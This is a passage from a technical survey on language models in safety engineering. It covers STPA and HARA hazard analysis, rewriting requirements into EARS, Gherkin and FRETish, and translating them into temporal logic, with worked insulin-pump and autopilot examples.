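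| The timing or order is wrong | The controller gives the dose half an hour after the reading that called for it, when glucose is already falling | Too much insulin |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The controller keeps the pump running after it has delivered the full dose | Too much insulin |

The analysts next look for causal scenarios, also called loss scenarios, which explain how each of these could happen. For example, the patient might receive a dose on top of an earlier one because they injected insulin with the pen after the pump reported a blocked tube, and the controller, though working as its designers intended, has no record of the injection. The controller might also have lost its memory of recent doses when the patient changed the battery.

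From these scenarios the analysts can write three safety constraints:

1. After a blockage alarm, the controller shall give no correction dose until the patient has entered any insulin they injected by hand.
2. After a loss of power, the controller shall give no correction dose until it has a complete record of the insulin taken in the past five hours.
3. If the controller has withheld a correction dose for 30 minutes while glucose is above the limit, it shall sound an alarm.

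The third constraint addresses the opposite hazard, which the other two create. Without it, a patient who slept through the controller's question would get no correction all night. The constraints still leave a gap, because the first one does not cover a patient who injects without waiting for a blockage alarm. A diabetes specialist would also have to set the five hours, the 30 minutes and the limit. The constraints would then have to be rewritten in fixed sentence patterns and translated into a formal language before a machine could check them.

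### Dividing the work

The work grows quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. In their framework, engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. GPT-4o receives all of this, including the diagram as an image, and drafts the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. An engineer then removes the bad ones and adds any that are missing.

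Raeisdanaei and colleagues used a language model to apply STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the *STPA Handbook*. Annotators who knew the method judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of 50 loss scenarios (98%) to be correct and useful. The second figure is too high. The researchers had also given the model hazards from the handbook's other examples, and the annotators accepted all 22 scenarios based on those hazards, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The researchers respond that STPA allows a scenario to link directly to a hazard, without an unsafe control action, but the satellite hazard is still irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. If those 22 scenarios were counted as incorrect, the score would be 27 of 50 (54%).

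*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of fault. The language model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies, so it can't skip a combination. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, the model also drafts the diagram of the control structure, and a controller missing from that diagram gets no slots. If the diagram omits the insulin pen, for example, every slot can be filled and the most instructive scenario still be missing. People who know the system should therefore check the diagram before the model fills any slots.

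The earliest experiments left even more to the analyst. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT 78 yes-or-no questions about a water heater, such as whether switching on the heating element too early could make the water dangerously hot. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers. By word count, about 35% of the text was correct and useful, and another 38% was correct but not useful. The proportion of incorrect text rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still a simple system with valves and a second loop. Models have improved enormously since, so these rates are out of date. A more lasting observation is that reading ChatGPT's reasons, including the wrong ones, often led the two analysts to insights that weren't in the answer.

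Qi, Zhao and colleagues (*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2023) compared three ways of using ChatGPT to analyze hazards in a car's automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system. When they asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT missed some unsafe control actions that human experts had already published. When they went through STPA one step at a time, it found all of the published ones and more. It found the most when experts examined each answer before asking the next question, but this also took the most time and skill. The published analyses are a weak baseline, because the experts who wrote them were not given the same extra time to look again.

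### Risk ratings in the car industry

Car makers use a related process called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), defined in the functional-safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers combine a malfunction, such as unwanted acceleration, with a driving situation, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead, to get a hazardous event. They rate its severity, its exposure (how often the situation arises) and its controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm). They then use a table to convert the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (strictest). Events below A get the label QM, for "quality management", meaning normal quality procedures are enough. For each event with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement for the vehicle.

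In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024), Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues automated hazard analysis with a chain of six GPT-4 prompts. Given only a description of the vehicle function, the chain generated possible malfunctions, 20 road layouts, hazardous events, severity ratings and safety goals, then picked representative events for the engineers to read. This took less than a day. The team, led from Volvo Cars, called the result a "version zero" that still needed expert review.

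For *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2024), Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues had nine safety experts from three companies review such an analysis without telling them whether a person or an AI had written it. They also found that rules combined every malfunction with every scenario better than the model did, because the task takes thoroughness and no creativity. Their most useful finding was that, without a description of the function, GPT-4 listed sensible hazards for automatic emergency braking, which is well documented publicly, but not for a newer function that steers around obstacles. This weakens the results for Qi and colleagues' emergency brake and for the handbook's wheel brakes, because in both cases the model may have been recalling a published analysis.

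Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases of unintended car acceleration from confidential industrial analyses, rather than public examples, and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models mostly scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but no more than 0.20 for reproducing the chain of events the experts described. The models tended to leave out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. Some of the low scores may understate the models' ability. In one example, the expert's answer includes a downhill road, but there is no slope in the printed summary of the scenario.

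The ratings were also poor. The best model's F1 score for ASILs, averaged so that rare levels count as much as common ones, was 0.261 out of 1. A few simple rules about speed, weather and distance scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Much of the error came from rating controllability. In one case, a car was already braking from 40 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crossed 33 metres ahead. The experts thought the driver could easily cope and assigned ASIL B, but the model rated the event as hard to control, which raised the ASIL to D. Experts should keep rating controllability for now, because it requires a sense of how drivers react.

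### Hazards from combinations

A household robot is harder to analyse than a car because its owner can ask it to do almost anything. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) start from an instruction, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing. Their program picks out the risk factors and looks up each one's physical properties in a set of rules that experts have checked. For instance, a child moves suddenly and unpredictably, and a delivery has to stay level. A model then works out how up to three such factors could combine to hurt someone. In the soup example, it found that the robot's emergency stop could prevent a collision with the child but scald them with the soup.

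In a second stage, the model uses this scenario, a robot safety standard and the robot's technical limits to write a requirement. In the soup example, the robot must limit its deceleration when it carries something hot and a collision is possible. This requirement is specific and testable, but it also settles a trade-off between two risks. Braking gently makes the child less likely to be burned but more likely to be hit, because the robot takes longer to stop. A safety engineer should make that choice after seeing figures for both risks, and might prefer to require a lid on the soup instead.

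Chen and colleagues expanded 48 situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Three people then rated 108 scenarios from different methods on a ten-point scale, without knowing which method had produced each one. For uncovering rare risks, ARGOS averaged 7.3, a plain prompt 6.4, and a prompt that made the model reason step by step 5.3. A second AI model, acting as judge, gave higher scores and ranked the step-by-step prompt above the plain one. The human reviewers had noticed that the step-by-step prompt's output was repetitive, which they called "Correct Nonsense". In a scenario about delivering hot water, it described the risk of slipping six times.

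### Estimating what everyone missed

All these scores describe the hazards on the list, but a safety engineer also wants to know which hazards are missing. There is no complete list to compare with, so evaluations usually measure coverage, the proportion of an expert team's hazards that the model also finds. But experts miss things too. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues had their model check which hazards in the *STPA Handbook* could lead to which losses, it correctly suggested a link missing from the handbook, between exposing a bystander to radiation and injuring them. A comparison with the handbook counts that suggestion as an error.

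*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating expert analyses as a baseline rather than as the truth, and recording where the experts disagree. It also proposes using unpublished or newly built cases, so that a model is less likely to have seen the answers.

A method from ecology, capture–recapture, can give a rough estimate of what both sides missed. Suppose two teams search independently. One finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂, and m hazards are on both lists. The first team found m of the second team's n₂ hazards, so it probably found about the same fraction of all the hazards there are. The estimated total is then:

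N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Figures from security testing show how the overlap between two groups' findings can be used to estimate what both missed. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 40 people looked for security weaknesses, half of them with a language model available. Both groups found 46 of the same weaknesses. The group with the model found 58 more, for a total of 104, and the group without it found 16 more, for a total of 62. The estimated number of weaknesses is 104 × 62 / 46, or about 140. The groups found 120 between them, so roughly 20 may have escaped everyone.

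The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes m too large and the estimate too low. Using two language models as the teams makes this worse. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that models and experts listed for cancer research papers. The models' lists were similar, whereas the experts' lists were different and complementary. If two models each list 40 hazards and share 38 of them, the formula implies that almost none are missing, even if both lists omit the hazards of a patient having an insulin pen. A model and a human team that work separately would make a better pair.

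Someone also has to decide when two differently worded hazards are the same. Tetteh and colleagues' tool at first reported total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same controllers. Matching items by shared words still found fewer matches than comparing their meanings, with a gap of 43 to 61 percentage points. If the number of matches, m, doubles, the estimated total halves, so an engineer should check the matches by hand before trusting the result.

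### What people add, and what the reviewing costs

Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. In studies that relied on prompts alone, the models produced useful candidates quickly but missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and suggested weak countermeasures. Much of the information the models lack is in private documents such as complaint records and old test reports. Human teams, by contrast, get tired of working through hundreds of combinations, and they can overlook a well-documented risk because they are thinking about what is new in their own design. Qi and colleagues hoped models would help most with these oversights.

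Combining people with a model does seem to help, though the best evidence comes from the security study. In 18 of its 20 matched pairs, the person with the model had more findings and a higher score. But the unassisted group found 16 weaknesses that the assisted group missed, of which 10 were of high severity and one was critical. The best individual score also came from someone working without a model. Some of that may be luck, because the groups were small, and the model may also have drawn people's attention to the kinds of weakness it was good at finding. A cautious hazard team would have some members make their own list of hazards before anyone reads the model's.

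A longer list of hazards takes more time to review. At five minutes each, 320 loss scenarios take almost 27 hours, and rejecting a plausible but irrelevant scenario takes as long as accepting a real one. Tighter prompts reduce the wasted time but also miss some hazards. When Qi and colleagues used a prompt tailored to STPA, the proportion of correct answers was about nine percentage points higher than with a bare question, but ChatGPT found 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than with a general-purpose prompt. For a dangerous system, the longer list is probably worth reviewing, provided that the reviewers have time to read it properly.

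Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a framework for medical devices that is meant to make each hazard quicker to judge. It presents every hazard with its source documents, assumptions and any warning signs, such as weak evidence or a possible duplicate. In one example, the makers of an infusion pump have changed the software that detects a blocked line. The model flags that the alarm may now come too late, and links this to the timing requirement, an earlier analysis, a test and a complaint. The reviewer sees that the hazard is already on file but the cause is new, so they merge the two entries and record why. The team has not yet tested the framework. They plan to measure duplicates, unsupported claims and the experts' time as well as coverage, and they would not count finding more hazards as a success by itself.

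The car study suggests that it would be dangerous to save time by letting the model discard the minor hazards before anyone reads them. When the models were given three worked examples, they gave the QM label to 11% of the events that experts had placed at ASIL C, the highest level in the collection. When they also had to write out their reasoning first, the figure was 39%. Overrating an event wastes money on unneeded precautions, but if a model labels a serious event as QM and nobody checks, the engineers never write a safety goal for it.

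## Rewriting free text as structured requirements

After the interviews and the hazard analysis, a project has transcripts, safety constraints, manuals and regulations. These documents may pack several rules into one sentence or spread one rule over several pages. Engineers usually rewrite them as a list of short requirements in fixed sentence patterns before anyone translates them into logic. Language models can do much of this work. Rewriting involves deciding exactly what each sentence requires and when, and a wrong decision is hard to spot in the finished list.

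### From a paragraph to a list

Suppose the notes contain these answers from the intensive-care nurse about the drug pump: "If there is air in the line, the pump must stop at once and sound the alarm. With noradrenaline, stopping is dangerous too."

The first task is to split the text into single requirements. *Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification* (Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi, 2026) counts a requirement as single if it has one subject, one action verb and one object. By that test the first sentence contains two requirements, one to stop and one to sound the alarm. Once they are split, a tester can find that the pump meets one but not the other. The second sentence is an exception to the requirement to stop. A program that handles the notes one sentence at a time may drop it because it contains no requirement of its own, and the pump would then stop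 for every patient. Copying the exception onto both requirements would also be wrong, because the alarm should sound whatever the drug.

Regulations are harder to split because they refer to one another. *Translating Requirements in Property Specification Patterns using LLMs* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2024) includes a sentence from a standard for cameras that replace car mirrors. The sentence requires the camera to cover at least the view that national rules require of a mirror of the same class. Engineers turned this into three requirements with figures, such as 60 metres and 20 metres, that do not appear in the sentence. They wrote one of the three in two ways. One version requires the view to be at least 4 metres wide at exactly 20 metres, and the other at 20 metres or more. Both are well formed, and a reader would need the mirror regulation to tell which is right.

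Engineers then remove duplicates, which are easier to find among short requirements. Near-duplicates need more care. If the nurse's wording is "at once" and the manual's is "within two seconds", merging the two hides a disagreement that someone should settle.

A glossary gives each term one meaning. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) put one in their prompt to explain, for example, that "water content" means humidity or moisture. In a control system, the glossary also has to connect words to signals. A nurse who says "air in the line" may mean any bubble, but the glossary might connect the phrase to a signal that the pump's sensor sends only for bubbles above a certain size. Models are weak at making this connection by themselves. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) describes models failing to link a requirement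 to the inputs and data types listed in the same document's tables.

Each requirement also needs a link to its source sentence, so that a reviewer can compare the two. In aerospace projects, engineers still make and maintain links between requirements documents largely by hand, according to *Automated Extraction and Cross Document Analysis of Aerospace Project Requirements Using LLMs*. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing*, automate the linking by numbering every sentence. The model returns only the numbers of the sentences that contain a requirement, and the program can reject any number that doesn't exist. The numbering would also let a reviewer easily look for omissions by listing the sentences that no requirement cites, which would probably include the noradrenaline sentence.

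### EARS and Gherkin

The last step is to put each requirement into a pattern. One popular set is the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Alistair Mavin and colleagues published in 2009. It has five patterns:

| Used for | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something that always applies | The … shall … | The pump shall record every dose |
| A state | While …, the … shall … | While it runs on battery, the pump shall show the remaining charge |
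| An event | When …, the … shall … | When the nurse presses "stop", the pump shall stop |
| An unwanted event | If …, then the … shall … | If the sensor detects air, then the pump shall sound the alarm |
| An optional feature | Where …, the … shall … | Where the pump has a wireless link, it shall encrypt patient data |

Practitioners like EARS because it takes little training and the results are easy to read, according to *On Systematically Building a Controlled Natural Language for Functional Requirements* (2020). However, the patterns are informal. For example, "When the sensor detects air, the pump shall stop" follows an EARS pattern but sets no time limit for stopping.

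Gherkin is a language for describing software behaviour in scenarios. "Given" sets the context, "when" names an event and "then" states the expected result. For the nurse's pump, a scenario might read "Given that the pump is delivering saline, when the sensor detects air in the line, then the pump stops." Tools such as Cucumber can match each step to code and run the scenario as a test. Clinicians can follow a scenario without training, but each test covers only the situation in its scenario. If nobody writes a scenario for noradrenaline, the pump could mishandle that drug and still pass every test.

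### FRETish and the autopilot requirement

FRETish is the restricted English used in NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). The standard language has six fields. Every permitted combination of fields has a defined meaning, so FRET can automatically turn a sentence into a logical formula. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) adds an optional seventh field for probabilities.

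| Field | What it states | In the autopilot requirement | If the writer omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode or period in which the rule applies | (none) | The rule applies throughout |
| Condition | What triggers the response | The aircraft exceeds its limits, the pilot is not in control, and the system is supported and free of failures | The response needs no trigger |
| Component | The part of the system that must obey | The autopilot | Not allowed |
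| "Shall" | That the behaviour is compulsory | shall | Not allowed |
| Timing | When the response must hold | immediately | "Eventually" |
| Response | What must be true | The pull-up command is on | Not allowed |

Here are two FRETish versions of the requirement, in which "&" means "and", "!" means "not", "standby" means that the pilot is in control and "apfail" means that the autopilot has failed:

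- `upon limits & !standby & supported & !apfail the autopilot shall immediately satisfy pullup`
- `whenever limits & !standby & supported & !apfail the autopilot shall immediately satisfy pullup`

With "upon", the autopilot must command a pull-up at the step where the whole condition becomes true, and the rule demands nothing more until the condition has become false and then true again. With "whenever", it must command a pull-up at every step where the condition is true. The following trace shows the difference, assuming that the system is supported and nothing fails:

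| Step | Outside limits? | Pilot in control? | "Upon" requires | "Whenever" requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | No | Pull-up | Pull-up |
| 3 | Yes | No | Nothing | Pull-up |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 | Yes | No | Pull-up | Pull-up |
| 6 | No | No | Nothing | Nothing |

At step 5 the aircraft has been outside its limits for some time, but the pilot has just let go of the controls, which makes the whole condition true again. An engineer who reads "upon" as "when the aircraft crosses a limit" might not expect a pull-up at this step.

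Neither version captures the word "latch" in the original, which suggests that the pull-up stays on once it has started. Replacing "immediately" with "until standby" in the first version would keep it on until the pilot takes control. That may be what the engineers wanted, but a model that picks an ending by itself has invented part of the requirement. (ARTEMIS, the tool by Mendoza and colleagues, uses FRETish as an intermediate step and has the user settle such choices.)

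The keywords can mislead people who know ordinary English or EARS. In FRETish, "if", "when" and "where" all mean the same as "upon", whereas in EARS "where" introduces an optional feature. *FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) illustrates the problem with a requirement that an autopilot shall maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected. The first FRETish version begins "if altitude_hold_selected" and says that the autopilot shall "always" maintain altitude. This means that once the pilot selects altitude hold, the autopilot must maintain altitude from then on, even after the pilot switches altitude hold off. The second version corrects this by moving the "if" into the response. A third limits the rule to cruising mode. The original sentence doesn't mention this restriction, and only someone who knew the aircraft could have supplied it.

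### How well models do the rewriting

Li and colleagues tested how well language models extract specifications from 37 documents about two drone autopilots and a self-driving system. Two experts had independently written temporal-logic specifications from these documents, checked each other's work and agreed on 603. When asked for all the specifications in a document at once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 52% of the experts' specifications, GPT-4o 47% and Llama 3.1 45%. Between 17% and 24% of what the models returned was wrong.

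The two common faults were oversimplification and fabrication. The models tended to produce simple limits, such as a maximum distance, rather than more complex behaviour, and they split a single speed limit for climbing and descending into two formulas. One manual says that a setting controls whether a drone faces the same way as the vehicle it follows or towards it. A model fabricated values for these behaviours, 0 and 1, which the text never mentions. According to Li and colleagues, the real values are 2 and 1, so one of the model's values happened to be correct. Comparing the output with the source sentence would have shown that both values were invented, even though a test on the drone would have confirmed one of them.

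Results improved when one model first marked the relevant sentences and another then converted them. Claude's share rose to 72%, Llama's to 63% and GPT-4o's to 51%, and the proportion of wrong output fell slightly for all three. In the document with the most specifications, Llama found 39 of the 44, whereas no model had found more than 15 in a single step. Some of the gain may come from better instructions, because the marking prompt described four kinds of relevant sentence and the original prompt did not. The marking prompt also told the model to leave out vague sentences, which makes sense for automated testing, but in a safety project those sentences should go back to the expert. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably find more.

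Roßkothen, Fuchß and colleagues (2026), in *On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs*, studied the use of language models to convert free text into MASTeR, a set of patterns similar to EARS. Students and researchers had earlier rewritten 249 requirements as 410, leaving about two-thirds of the originals unsplit but dividing one into 11. Five specialists at Vector Informatik, a supplier of car software, then compared these rewrites with those of several models, without knowing that people had written any of them. The specialists would have accepted 68% of the rewrites by the model Qwen3 as written or after a few seconds' editing, compared with 69% of the human ones. They found 11% of Qwen3's rewrites and 15% of the human ones no help at all.

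When people had split a requirement in two, their rewrites were rated better than Qwen3's, averaging 1.65 against 2.20 on a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst. This advantage disappeared for requirements split into three or more, but both groups of requirements were small. The specialists rated how useful each rewrite was and gave no reasons, so the scores don't show how often a rewrite changed the meaning.

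Roßkothen and colleagues also had a second model review each rewrite so that the first could improve it, but this made almost no difference to Qwen3's average rating. If the reviewing model comments that a requirement lacks a specific value, the program withholds the comment from the rewriting model so that it doesn't make up a number. A safety team should keep those comments as a list of questions for the expert.

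In a paper for the MoDRE 2026 workshop, Darif and colleagues tested what to put in the prompt. They had models rewrite 98 passages from an avionics standard as 146 requirements, and scored how well the models split the passages into requirements, chose a pattern for each one and filled it in. With instructions alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.70 out of 1 on requirements about error handling and 0.64 on requirements about communication. Adding eight worked examples raised these scores to 0.75 and 0.83. When the researchers also added relevant passages from the standard, the scores fell to 0.69 and 0.80, and they concluded that the extra context had confused the model.

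However, the overall score leaves out how many of the expected requirements the model produced. For error handling, it produced 64% of them with examples alone and 85% with the added passages. The added passages made the wording worse but the list more complete, and in a safety project a missing requirement is usually more serious than a badly worded one. The wording was also scored strictly, with "error" marked wrong where the reference said "detected error".

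In the Gherkin trial, Hassani and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 each turn 30 Canadian food-safety provisions into specifications. Ten software students rated the 60 specifications, two students to each. They rated 95% of them mostly or fully relevant and 94% mostly or fully complete, with no reliable difference between the models. But 64 of their 105 written comments pointed out a possible problem, including 25 about omissions and 16 about irrelevant or invented content. The raters knew Gherkin but weren't food inspectors, and they had no reference version, so they may well have missed some omissions. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious risk, because software can then pass every test and still break the law.

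### What a fixed pattern cannot fix

A specification can follow the given-when-then form and still state the wrong rule, as the model's versions of two provisions did. One of the food provisions covers labels on imported products. If a label shows the name of the Canadian company responsible, the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" must come before the name in English and French, unless the label gives the product's origin. The model's version required the label to show the company's name and left out the words "Imported by". Another provision requires inspectors to calculate the quantity of a liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The model wrote a scenario in which the system refuses to record a measurement until the liquid is at 20 °C.

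Splitting a passage can lose exceptions and conditions even when every resulting sentence is accurate. In an example from *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, the phrase "switches from rate damp" means that the rule applies only if the spacecraft was in that mode beforehand. Models may fail to treat such a phrase as a condition. An exception in a different paragraph, or in a section heading such as "Normal operation", is even easier to lose. One precaution is to show the expert the new requirements next to the whole original passage and ask what is missing.

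Fixed fields help reveal missing details, as long as they aren't filled by default. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, all 14 top-level requirements lacked a timing, so FRET defaulted to "eventually" for each one. The researchers added "until" clauses to all 28 of the more detailed requirements below them. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which covers a robot that helps people dress, notes that the original text often omits timing and that engineers usually have to get it from developers and domain experts. A tool for safety work could require the timing field to be filled in.

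Some requirements don't fit the patterns. Mavridou and colleagues could express 334 of 391 probabilistic requirements in FRETish. Many of the rest had a time window that did not start at zero, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". A model told to use a pattern may change such a requirement to fit the nearest one, for example by writing "within 2 time units", which also allows a response before 0.5 time units.

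Mavridou and colleagues also show roughly how much human work remains. They spent about 30 hours over several months discussing 21 requirements for an aircraft's perception system with their industrial partner, who knew formal logic, to make sure the formal versions matched what the partner meant. In one published example, the required probability is greater than "0.99%" in the English but greater than 0.9999 in the FRETish. The English is almost certainly a slip, since a detector that works 1% of the time would be useless. But the intended figure could have been 99% or 99.99%, and 99% allows a hundred times as many failures.

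## Translating requirements into formal logic

Ordinary software can turn a requirement written in FRETish into a formula. But most requirements stay in plain English, and someone who knows temporal logic has to translate them by hand. This is slow, and even specialists make mistakes. Researchers have tried several ways of using language models to do the translation. On a varied set of sentences, the better models of early 2026 translated roughly four out of five correctly on the first attempt.

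### From words to signals and operators

In *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs* (2026), Meng, Lorch and colleagues at GE Aerospace split the translation into steps small enough for a model with seven billion parameters. They tested the method on 19 requirements for an aircraft's landing gear, but the same steps apply to the autopilot.

The model first replaces each basic statement, called an atomic proposition, with a placeholder, so the requirement becomes something like "If P1 and not P2, then P3". An atomic proposition is either true or false at any given step and should contain no "and", "not" or reference to time. "The aircraft exceeds its limits" qualifies, but "the aircraft exceeds its limits without a failure" should be split into two propositions. The model then translates the sentence with placeholders into logical operators, without technical vocabulary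 to interfere.

Next, a program replaces each placeholder with the closest match from a list of the project's signals, which engineers supply or take from a glossary. The closest match can still be the wrong signal, as with the nurse's "air in the line".

A parser then checks the grammar, for instance that every bracket closes and that "until" has something on both sides. If the formula fails, the tool returns it to the model for repair. Finally, the tool translates the formula back into English for the engineer, once with the language model and once with fixed rules that keep the brackets. The rule-based translation is clumsier but safer, because the model might write a plausible sentence that differs from what the formula expresses. The parser can't detect a formula with the wrong meaning, since it accepts any that is well-formed.

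### Two formulas for the autopilot

The condition in the autopilot requirement has four parts, which the letter c can stand for:

c = limits ∧ ¬standby ∧ supported ∧ ¬apfail

The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The names are those of the FRETish versions, where "standby" means that the pilot is in control. The "whenever" version of the requirement is then short:

G(c → pullup)

The arrow means "if … then". An "if … then" statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. G is the "always" operator. The "upon" version is longer:

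(c → pullup) ∧ G((¬c ∧ X c) → X pullup)

X is the "next" operator. If c is false at one step and true at the next, the part after G requires a pull-up at that next step. The first bracket covers a trace that begins with c already true, which has no earlier step at which c was false. Without it, the formula would look right but would ignore an aircraft that is already outside its limits when the trace begins.

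Any trace that satisfies the "whenever" formula also satisfies the "upon" formula, so "whenever" is the stricter rule.

The word "latch" is also easy to mistranslate. To keep the pull-up on until the pilot takes control, a translator might replace "pullup" with "pullup U standby". But U requires its right side to eventually become true, so the autopilot would break the rule if the pilot never took over. The "weak until" operator, written W, does not require this.

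### Methods of translation

The simplest method is to give a model the sentence and ask for the formula. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sentences came from textbooks and from Little Tricky Logic, a collection full of common sources of error. Even with the proposition names supplied, only 24% of the formulas, averaged over all models and prompts, were logically equivalent to the reference. When the models built each formula as a nested Python object, the best two reached about 61%. In that format, the "whenever" rule looks something like `Always(Implies(c, pullup))`, which forces the model to state what each operator applies to. The models' familiarity with Python may also have helped.

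An early alternative, nl2spec (2023), breaks the sentence into fragments and shows the user a formula for each. If the formula for a fragment such as "the pilot is not in control" is wrong, the user corrects it and the model rebuilds the full formula. On 36 deliberately hard sentences, such corrections raised accuracy from 44% to 86% with OpenAI's Codex model and from 33% to 58% with GPT-3.5. However, the user has to read logic to make these corrections, and Mendoza and colleagues point out that inspecting a formula can be as hard as writing one.

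Their own tool, ARTEMIS, has the model write FRETish and uses a fixed algorithm to produce the formula, which they found more accurate than direct translation. The algorithm always includes the first bracket of the "upon" formula. Req2LTL, the tool in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), similarly has the model arrange the requirement in a layered outline, which fixed rules convert to LTL. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* adds a dictionary that ties technical jargon to exact propositions. On real aerospace requirements, 85% of its output was correct, and it recovered 88% of the expected formulas. These methods are limited to requirements that fit the intermediate language.

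Some companies can't send confidential requirements to an outside service, which limits them to models small enough to run on their own computers. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) combines such models with conventional software that adds similar sentences and their known translations to the prompt, blocks any word that would break the grammar of LTL, returns parsing errors to the model and checks the finished formulas for contradictions. On 70 test sentences, the full system raised Mistral-7B's share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 93%, but its share of correct ones rose only from 7% to 39%.

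The similar examples improved the formulas' meaning the most. With the larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, describing the grammar in the prompt without enforcing it cut the proportion of correct formulas from 69% to 34%. Enforcing the grammar raised it to 50%, and adding the examples raised it to 76%.

AutoSafeLTL, which Li, Tian and Zhong (2025) describe in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, repairs formulas that conflict with a given safety rule. A program searches for a counterexample, a trace that the formula allows but the rule forbids. If it finds one, a language model explains the conflict, a second rewrites the formula, and the program searches again. AutoSafeLTL produced a formula within 25 rounds for 36 of 50 driving instructions. None of these formulas violated the rule, and the researchers rated the output as 88% consistent with the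 instructions.

Their worked example shows how a repair can destroy a requirement. The instruction begins by telling the driver to go straight for 200 metres. After three rounds, the formula for that part had become:

F(straight_200m) ∨ G(¬straight_200m)

The sign ∨ means "or", so the formula is satisfied if the car goes straight for 200 metres at some point or if it never does. Every possible trip meets this condition, so the instruction no longer constrains the car. The safety rule in the example is doubtful too. Read literally, it requires a driver who always keeps to a certain sequence of moves to be arriving at the destination at every step of the trip, and a violation rate of zero means little if the rule is wrong.

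### What counts as a correct formula

The crudest way to score a translation is to check whether it matches a reference formula character for character, which can reject formulas that are equivalent to the reference. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate requirements for robots that work with people into 72 queries for UPPAAL, a program that can estimate the probability of an outcome by simulating a system many times. Only 25 queries (34.7%) matched the reference exactly. A language model acting as judge accepted another 31 as equivalent, which raised the score to 77.8%.

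Many of the differences were trivial, such as "A and B" for "B and A", or "not A, or B" for "if A then B". Others call for more caution. For example, one query may check whether a robot has reached its target by its coordinates, and another by whether its navigation action has finished. These checks may be equivalent in a simulation, but on a real floor the wheels could slip and the software could still report that the robot had arrived. The judge can also make mistakes. It accepted all 25 inexact queries in the factory scenario but only 3 of 12 in another.

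A program called a model checker can test whether two LTL formulas are equivalent by searching for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent. Both must use the same names for the same things, because the program would otherwise treat "pilot_off" in one and "¬standby" in the other as unrelated.

The model checker can also show which formula is stricter. In tests by Danso and colleagues, about 10% of the formulas were weaker than the reference and about 7% were stricter. They interpret this as a tendency towards overly strict formulas, but by their own definitions, overly weak formulas were more common. In safety work, a formula that is too weak is usually more dangerous because it allows bad behaviour.

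Even a proof that a formula is equivalent to the reference is only as reliable as the reference, and some sentences have more than one fair reading. One of nl2spec's hard sentences is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The official answer requires c to hold eventually whenever at least one of a and b is false. LTLGuard produced a formula that requires this only when both are false, which is at least as natural a reading. When Andresel and colleagues gave the tool an almost identical example with the official reading, it produced the official answer. When they changed the reading in the stored example, the output changed to match. A strict score therefore partly measures whether the tool's output matches one expert's reading of ambiguous sentences.

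The reference formula can also be plainly wrong. One of the landing-gear requirements says that, in normal mode, the valves that move the gear may operate only when all three doors are open. The reference formula by Meng and colleagues keeps the valves off *until* the system is in normal mode with the doors open. This also forbids moving the gear when normal mode is off, a case the requirement doesn't cover. And because U ("until") requires its right side to eventually become true, the formula requires the doors to open repeatedly, forever. The model's translation had the same structure, so it received full marks.

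### Results with newer models

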